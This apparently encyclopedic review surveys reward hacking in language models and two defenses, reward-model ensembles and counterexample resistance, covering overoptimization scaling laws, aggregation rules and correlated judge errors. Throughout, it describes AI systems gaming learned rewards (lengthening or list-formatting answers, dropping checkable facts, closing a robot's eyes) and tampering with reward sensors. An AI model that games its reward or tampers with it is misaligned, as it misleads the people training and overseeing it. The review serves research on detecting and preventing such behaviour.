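# Multiple rewards and counterexample resistance as defenses against reward hacking

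## Reward hacking and the two defenses proposed in 2016

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. The standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn the reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem with this fictional robot and listed ten preliminary ways to prevent it. Two of them later grew into lines of research on language models: combining several rewards instead of relying on one, and training a learned reward to withstand the inputs that fool it.

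The robot's reward is a proxy, a score that stands in for what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, where a policy is the model or rule that picks the behavior. Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values cleaning each equally, but the robot gets reward only for the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. The paper proves that when all randomized policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The definition is strict, because one such pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find it.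 Still, the result leaves little hope of writing down an unhackable proxy, and practical work studies how far a proxy can be optimized before the true reward suffers.

### How a learned reward works

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People picked the clip they preferred, and a neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applies the same method to text. People compare two summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the reward model's score.

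The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives responses $y$ and $y'$ the scores $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

When two options have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option about a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still produce quite different scores, which makes them harder to average. Christiano and colleagues faced this problem in 2017 when they trained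 several predictors on resampled data, and they normalized each one before averaging.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far either method has moved the new policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$. It is the average of $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$ over the new policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n, the conventional formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 6, and choosing among 60,000 gives only about 10.

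In reinforcement learning, designers usually subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the reason plainly: the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the original model. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current version dates from September 2026, most implementations still use it. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the best possible policy has an exact form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states as

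$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

A response that the starting model would almost never write needs an enormous score to become common. This blocks a good deal of nonsense, but not responses that the starting model is fairly likely to write and the reward model scores far too high.

### Overoptimization

Optimizing a policy hard enough against a proxy reward eventually makes true quality fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this stage, called overoptimization, from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy was the wrong target.

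Tracing the rise and fall takes thousands of quality judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a machine in their place. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of true human judgment, and they called it the gold model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the researchers optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

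$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

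They tied the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy wastes part of the optimization because some responses win by luck, but under their assumptions noise alone never lowers true quality. True quality falls mainly because of responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

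In these experiments, the popular KL penalty worked like early stopping. For a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Lambert, however, says a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to training settings, so tuning may explain the difference. More importantly here, they also warned that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a gold model and its proxy could share blind spots that a person would notice.

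The 2022 curves left one thing out. More comparisons helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

A designer should therefore let the policy move further only as fast as log M grows. Collecting more data brings steeply diminishing returns. According to the formula alone, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues checked the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fitted the results barely better than log M itself, so the slow growth is more certain than its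 exact shape. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

The ceiling in their theorem holds however the comparisons are turned into a score. Under the theorem's assumptions, a group of reward models that all learn from the same comparisons may therefore get closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. The theorem does not cover searching for counterexamples, which are bad responses that a reward model scores highly. It assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, but such a search picks pairs based on what the reward model got wrong.

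A more accurate reward model is not always a safer target for optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative-writing judges that compare two stories and output a verdict instead of a number. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train policies, those that answered directly produced higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 on the gold model's Elo scale and fell to 501 by the end of the run. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference, and a limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward will remain reliable under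 optimization.

### The two proposals

The 2016 proposal for multiple rewards covers both different physical implementations of the same function and different proxies for the same informal objective. For the cleaning robot, different implementations might be two cameras that both count visible mess, while different proxies might be a camera and a rating from the people who work in the office. Two cameras guard against a broken lens but not against a robot that sweeps dirt under the rug, which an office worker might well discover. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining the scores by averaging, taking the minimum, taking quantiles, "or something else entirely".

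They caution that some bad behaviors may affect all the rewards in a correlated manner. In the noise model of Gao and colleagues, such correlation limits the benefit of averaging rewards. If noise and true quality have equal variance across responses, selecting on one proxy improves true quality by half as much as it improves the proxy score. Averaging four proxies with independent noise raises that fraction to four fifths, but it stays at half if all four have the same noise.

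Counterexample resistance is meant to protect learned rewards, which are neural networks, from adversarial examples, inputs that provoke a confident wrong answer. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests adversarial training, which finds such inputs and trains the network on them with the right label. It says that architectural decisions and weight uncertainty may also help. Weight uncertainty replaces each fixed connection strength in the network with a probability distribution, so that the network's outputs can reflect uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. The paper notes that counterexamples are only one form of reward hacking, so resisting them can address only part of the problem.

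*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a further limit. Someone attacking an image classifier can feed it any picture, while an agent can exploit only the errors it can reach through its own behavior. Adversarial training may therefore focus on inputs that no policy would produce and miss the ones that a policy would.

The same list of ten includes adversarial reward functions, which are easy to confuse with counterexample resistance. Counterexample resistance makes a fixed reward function more robust, whereas an adversarial reward function is itself an agent that searches for scenarios the system rates highly but a human rates low. Amodei and colleagues say this agent must be more powerful than the one it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they do not specify.

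Later work draws on both ideas. Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to discover weaknesses in a reward model, having the user review what they find, and adding the reviewed cases to the training data. They worried that the extra labeling might cost too much. Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that k rounds of retraining on fresh feedback could add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same from round to round. The whole gain comes from reducing the $\beta$ term, which represents the damage from unfamiliar responses. The loss from plain noise is unchanged, and averaging works best against that noise.

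### Which causes the defenses can reach

Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking to six general causes. They link counterexample resistance to one of these, learned abstract rewards, but do not specify which causes the use of multiple rewards should address. The matches in the table are therefore inferred from how each defense works.

| Cause | Example | Multiple rewards | Counterexample resistance |
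|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract rewards: a network must learn a concept | The network gives some odd input a huge score | Help if the networks err on different inputs | Built for this case |
| Goodhart's law: a correlation breaks under pressure | The robot pours bleach down the drain because bleach use tracked cleaning | Help if the proxies break at different points | Helps only if the reward is learned and people can recognize the failure |
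| Partially observed goals | The robot closes its eyes | Help if another sensor sees what the first misses | Helps only if the trick leaves a visible trace |
| Complicated systems | A software bug hands out reward | Help if the implementations do not share the bug | Little use; the bug needs fixing |
| Feedback loops | Popular ads get larger type and so become more popular | Help if one measure sits outside the loop | Little use |
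| Environmental embedding | The agent alters the sensor that counts the score | Raise the number of things to alter | No use once the agent bypasses the reward |

Leike and colleagues make the main distinction in this list, between reward gaming, in which the reward function itself gives a high score to bad behavior, and reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, but tampering may require stronger software and hardware around the reward model, however accurate that model is. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could penalize tampering whose effects appear in its inputs. That works only while the original reward function still determines the reward. Amodei and colleagues' list includes other defenses against an agent replacing that function,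 such as isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, or penalizing a plan to overwrite the reward before the agent carries it out.

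## Combining several reward models into one score

The usual way to apply multiple rewards to a language model is an ensemble. Several reward models score the same response, and an aggregation rule combines their scores into one number, which best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning uses as it would a single reward model's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. Later work still starts from the three aggregation rules it compared.

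### Three aggregation rules

Suppose $k$ reward models give a response $y$ the scores $r_1(y), \dots, r_k(y)$, and call their average $\bar r(y)$. The three rules are

$$R_{\text{mean}}(y) = \bar r(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i(y)$$

$$R_{\text{min}}(y) = \min_i r_i(y)$$

$$R_{\text{var}}(y) = \bar r(y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\bigl(r_i(y) - \bar r(y)\bigr)^2$$

Coste and colleagues use the term "worst-case optimization" for scoring a response by the minimum of the reward models' scores. In their "uncertainty-weighted optimization", the score is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, so a larger $\lambda$ penalizes disagreement between the models more heavily.

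Each rule relies on a different assumption about the members' errors. The mean works when the errors cancel out. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the members are independent draws from a distribution of reward models, and that the average of that distribution equals the true reward on every response. Under these assumptions, optimizing against the mean of $n$ members comes close to optimizing the true reward itself, and the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many members. The second assumption is the harder one to meet. If every reward model from a given training process overrates long answers, their average does too, and adding more members doesn't correct it.

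Taking the lowest score avoids overrating a response as long as at least one reward model does not overrate it. A variance penalty helps only when the models give different scores to the responses that some of them get wrong. Neither method requires knowing which model is wrong.

An invented example with three reward models shows the difference. The variance penalty here has a weight of 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
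|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Fools one model | 4.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −0.29 |
| Fools all three | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Of the first two answers, the mean favors the one that fools a single model, because its one score of 4.0 outweighs its two low ones. The minimum and the variance penalty both favor the good answer, but if the penalty's weight is below about 0.12, the variance penalty, like the mean, favors the answer that fools one model. Once the answer that fools all three models is available, every rule picks it. That answer has the lowest variance in the table, so the variance penalty barely lowers its score.

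The rules also need scores on a common scale, which training on comparisons does not guarantee. Subtracting ten from every score of the third model doesn't change how the mean ranks the answers, but it makes the minimum depend on the third model alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore uses data kept separate from the final test to shift and rescale each judge's scores before combining them.

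### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for human preferences as the gold model. The ensemble had five reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs. They shared the same training comparisons and settings and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers tested one version with labels that matched the gold model's choices and another with 25 percent of the labels flipped, because human annotators disagree about that often.

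Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones (the abstract says "up to 70%"). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero, so win rates give a better sense of the gain. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's choice on about 58 percent of prompts, and the three rules' win rates were within a percentage point of one another. When the ensemble's members had 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was about 72 percent for the mean and about 74 percent for the variance penalty.

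The rules differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the overoptimization with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. With noisy labels, the mean did best at a KL penalty of 0.1, which was also higher than the conservative rules needed. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable.

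The members' disagreement during training helps explain the gap. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when it trained with the variance penalty. The small increase is unsurprising because the penalty discourages disagreement. The growth under the mean is more informative because it is consistent with the policy drifting toward responses that only some members overrate.

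Optimizing against the individual reward model with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower error did. A designer who chose one model by its test error could easily have picked a worse target, which is a reason to train several.

In the sample answers, a policy trained on one reward model correctly named the closest airport to Seattle, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty rambled less, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is much closer and to the south. The penalty helps with such a mistake only if at least one reward model in the ensemble gives it a lower score than the others do.

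Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little. The setup was favorable to ensembles because it used random label flips, which do not favor any particular kind of bad answer. People's mistakes often do, for example when they reward confident writing.

Later tests give less reason to prefer the conservative rules in general. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of choosing among 32 answers to grade-school math problems, using up to five judges. Their results imply that, on 120 test problems, the mean selected a correct answer 12 times, the minimum 13 times and the best single judge 9 times. No rule clearly beat the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges chose better answers than one, by a small but statistically detectable margin. The model writing the answers was weak and only 3 percent of them were correct,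 so the test could have missed a moderate difference between rules.

Ensembles protect less well against reward hacking as optimization continues. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of the probability they gave to "Yes". Averaging logarithms penalizes a solution that any one judge firmly rejects. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy on the math problems rose at first. With more training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

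### One expression behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules follow from one formula. They treat a response's reward as a probability distribution $p$ instead of a single number. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score equal probability. They then imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a more pessimistic distribution $Q$, but who pays for moving away from $p$. The price is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two, and the adversary looks for the lowest total:

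$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The adversary's best $Q$ multiplies the probability of each score $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, which moves weight toward low scores. For the answer with scores 4.0, 0.1 and 0.1, with $\beta = 1$, the weight on 4.0 falls from a third to 1 percent, and the combined score is about 0.50. The good answer ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.99.

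When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot move, and the formula becomes the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can move freely and puts all the weight on the lowest score, so the formula becomes the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

The derivation exposes a weakness of the variance penalty. With $\beta$ at 1, the matching weight is 0.5, and the penalty gave the answer that fools one model a score of −0.29. That is lower than any member's score, so no reweighting of the three scores could produce it. An unusually high score raises the variance just as much as an equally unusual low one. This does little harm when scores spread evenly around their average, but here a single high score causes nearly all the variance.

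Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty in training, so that designers don't have to tune $\lambda$. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 results, because a KL penalty of 0.01 would imply a weight of 50, while Coste and colleagues used weights such as 0.1 and 0.5. When $\beta$ is this small, the exact formula gives almost the minimum, but a variance penalty with a weight of 50 would push scores far below it. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal, and suspect that a hand-tuned weight may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty. The variance is also hard to estimate, and they put its relative error at about 71 percent with five members.

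The mathematics alone does not require pessimism either, since the same paper derives an optimistic formula, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning. This formula raises the score of an uncertain response and would give the answer that exploits one model a score of about 2.94. The case for the pessimistic version is that optimization pushes a policy toward responses with overestimated rewards. The paper contains no training experiments to show how pessimistic a designer should be.

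### Cheaper ensembles and better uncertainty

Every member of an ensemble must score every response, so running five reward models takes roughly five times as much compute as running one. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, five reward models of 44 million parameters add little compute, but five of 1.3 billion parameters are together more than four times the policy's size.

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble whose reward models share most of their network. One encoder turns the response into a list of numbers, and three small scoring layers, called heads, each compute a reward from that list. The final score is the lowest of the three rewards. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this ensemble reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models, with less memory and training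 time. Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three heads because they understood earlier work to have found no gain from a fourth member, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain.

If a shared encoder turns a bad answer and a good one into nearly the same numbers, every head will score them nearly alike, and no rule for combining their scores can recover the difference. One compromise is to give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added throughout a fixed network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Another option is to average the members' weights into a single network. Scoring then takes no more compute than with one model, but averaging discards the disagreement that the minimum and the variance penalty depend on.

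In *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich tested how well several methods that need less compute estimate uncertainty. They compared ensembles of small heads, LoRA ensembles and two methods that need only one trained model. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes. A Bayesian linear head calculates how uncertain the weights of the final layer are. Each method produced a reward with an interval around it. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two responses being compared did not overlap. The ranking score rose for confident correct predictions and fell for confident mistakes.

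The Bayesian head scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The underlying model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network fixed did much better when the network had already learned to predict preferences, while LoRA ensembles and dropout did better when starting from a general-purpose model. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The researchers also pulled every head's scores toward zero during training, because arbitrary offsets between heads would otherwise look like disagreement.

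The researchers tested on fixed comparisons and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. A method that reports low confidence when it misjudges ordinary responses may still report high confidence when it misjudges the responses a policy finds during training.

### The price of caution

Conservative rules can also reject good answers. Suppose an excellent but unusual answer scores 3.0, 3.0 and 0.5 because one reward model underrates it. The minimum gives it 0.5 and ranks it below the ordinary good answer, which gets 0.8. The variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 gives it about 1.47 and ranks it above the ordinary answer. Because the minimum uses only the lowest score, one reward model that consistently underrates a certain kind of good answer can keep the policy from learning to produce it. Coste and colleagues recognized this risk, although the minimum did well in their experiments.

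Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) give a different warning about caution in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They tried three values of a coefficient that controlled how closely the policy stayed to its starting point. They then trained each policy further on the mean score of three reward models while tracking its accuracy on math problems. Their measure of hacking damage rose with the coefficient, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

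This result concerns conservative training. The later stage maximized the plain mean, so the result isn't evidence against aggregating with the minimum or a variance penalty. The evidence about conservative training is also weak. The damage measure adds up only the periods when the reward has grown more than accuracy, each relative to its starting value. In the least conservative run, the gap between the two swung to about minus three million, which suggests division by a starting value near zero. That swing alone could make the run look safest. The coefficient also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later stage, so the runs differed in two ways. Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the more conservative policies' responses, but they measured almost the same variety in all three policies, and their proof implies that a higher coefficient should increase it.

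All of these rules reduce disagreement to one number. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) instead keeps a range of possible rewards when two sources conflict. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. The method simulates mixtures of the behavior that each reward would produce, then infers a reward that would explain each mixture. Measured by the true reward, an agent that follows any of the inferred rewards does at least as well as one that follows the worse of the two original rewards. The agent can also delay irreversible steps until it learns more.

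The researchers tested this only in a small simulated kitchen, where a version of the trade-off also appeared. One reward strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both gave pasta a little value. The basic method made dough, which can become cake or toast but not pasta. A more cautious variant left the flour unused in case Alice wanted pasta.

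## When all the reward signals share the same mistake

Combining rewards helps only if the rewards make different mistakes, and the 2016 proposal warned that they might not. Coste and colleagues' five reward models were unlikely to differ much, since they started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons. Later researchers also varied the pretraining, replaced artificial labels with human ones, and examined what the trained policies wrote.

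### Different seeds, same habits

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

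Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for an assistant's replies. The third rewarded news summaries for consistency with the article, as judged by a model trained to tell whether one text supports another.

The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but often disagreed about which of 64 summaries was best. The largest ones matched people's preferences between Reddit summaries about 71 percent of the time, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. When choosing from 64 summaries, two models with the same pretraining made the same choice 43 percent of the time, and two with different pretraining did so only 26 percent of the time.

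Ensembles with more varied members performed better. The researchers used a larger reward model to compare each chosen summary with one from the starting policy, and counted how often the chosen summary won. The table gives the results for the largest reward models. Each ensemble averages the scores of five models.

| Reward used to choose among 64 summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |
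| Ensemble with different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% |

The aggregation rule mattered less. With different pretraining, the minimum reached 88.3 percent, still above every rule applied to the less varied ensemble.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point and widened the gaps. When the researchers halved the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 on the assistant task with the smallest reward models, the larger model's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained on a single reward model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 for those trained on an ensemble whose members shared pretraining. It fell only from 1.75 to 1.22 when the ensemble's members had different pretraining.

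Several hacks persisted even with the more varied ensembles. About 8 percent of responses in the assistant preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's answers were, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a short, vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

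Some of these habits came from people's slight preferences for longer summaries and for summaries that copied more of the source text, which optimization magnified. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common in the replies people preferred and those they rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates its uncertainty well for responses near the border between good and bad, but not for responses far from the training data. A policy can learn to produce those distant responses, and all the reward models in the ensemble may then extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

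Coste and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion, and differences in experimental design help explain why. In their experiments, a gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so if it overrated long answers, long answers counted as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and searched the outputs for specific hacks. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every penalty strength, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked scores over the course of training. A policy partway through training may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses available at its distance from the starting point.

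The choice of evaluator mattered within the 2023 study too, because an evaluator that shares the ensemble's errors makes the ensemble look safer than it is. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the models it was checking. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, to compare responses, they found more reward hacking.

### How many judges a panel is worth

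The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the summed error contains $J$ individual variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, each averaging $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the averaged error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl[1 + (J-1)\rho\bigr]$$

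With independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of judges equals the actual number when $\rho$ is zero, but it cannot exceed $1/\rho$ when $\rho$ is positive, no matter how many judges are added.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

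$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such error. Some correlation is unavoidable because some sentences are ambiguous to everyone. But a simulated panel of ten people, drawn from the human labels, was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

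Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Separately, asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94. When the nine judges instead chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does, the effective number was 1.99.

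Kohli measured judges on fixed items, with no policy optimizing against them, and optimization could make the judges' errors either more or less correlated. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a policy's responses after the policy had trained on one of those models, which suggests that their errors became less correlated. But a policy that trains on the panel's average gets the highest reward from responses that every judge overrates, so it may move toward the errors the judges share.

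### Why disagreement cannot expose a shared error

A designer might hope to catch bad responses by watching for disagreement among the judges. Afrin and Shihab show why this misses shared errors. In their simplest model, each judge's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ that belongs to judge $j$ alone. If all these parts are independent of one another, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

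where $D$ is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. The shared part raises the error of the average but has no effect on disagreement. Judges can therefore disagree widely while their average is accurate, or agree closely while it is badly wrong.

More sophisticated analysis of the same scores would not help either. In the earlier example, all three models gave the misjudged answer scores close to 2. Those scores would be the same whether the answer's true quality was 2, making them accurate, or 0, making each about 2 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, no calculation on the models' scores can identify a shared error without an outside measure of quality or some further assumption about the errors.

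If the outside measure contains random noise, that noise enters every judge's measured error in the same way and looks exactly like a shared mistake. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this, but such pairs are hard to find for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two learned evaluators from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

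Searching through more responses makes any remaining error more costly. Suppose an ensemble picks the best of $K$ responses by its average score, and the averaged error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. On average, the winner's score then exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any constant offset in the judges' scores for that prompt. The table takes $K = 64$, no offset, and an error variance of 1 for each judge.

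| Panel | Variance of the averaged error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.29 |
| Five judges with correlation 0.4 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
| Unlimited judges with correlation 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.82 |

The same formula shows how many more responses a panel can choose among before its bound matches a single judge's. The bound is 2.88 for one judge choosing among 64 responses. Five independent judges reach it at about a billion responses, and five judges with a correlation of 0.4 reach it at about 3,000.

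These figures are upper limits, and they depend on the assumption about tails. A reward model that occasionally gives a strange response an enormous score would violate that assumption. The guarantee also may not hold when a policy trains against the judges, because training can change how their errors are distributed.

Afrin and Shihab also ran small audits on real models, and the results fit the theory. In one, a panel of four judges had an effective number of about 1.5. In the grade-school math test, using five judges instead of one reduced how much scores overstated quality by 0.107 on the calibrated scale, but raised the share of correct answers selected by only 2.8 percentage points. An ensemble can make scores more accurate without finding many better answers, although only 41 percent of the problems had a correct answer to find. The researchers also tried to derive a guaranteed limit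 on the error from the math data, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Signals that measure different things

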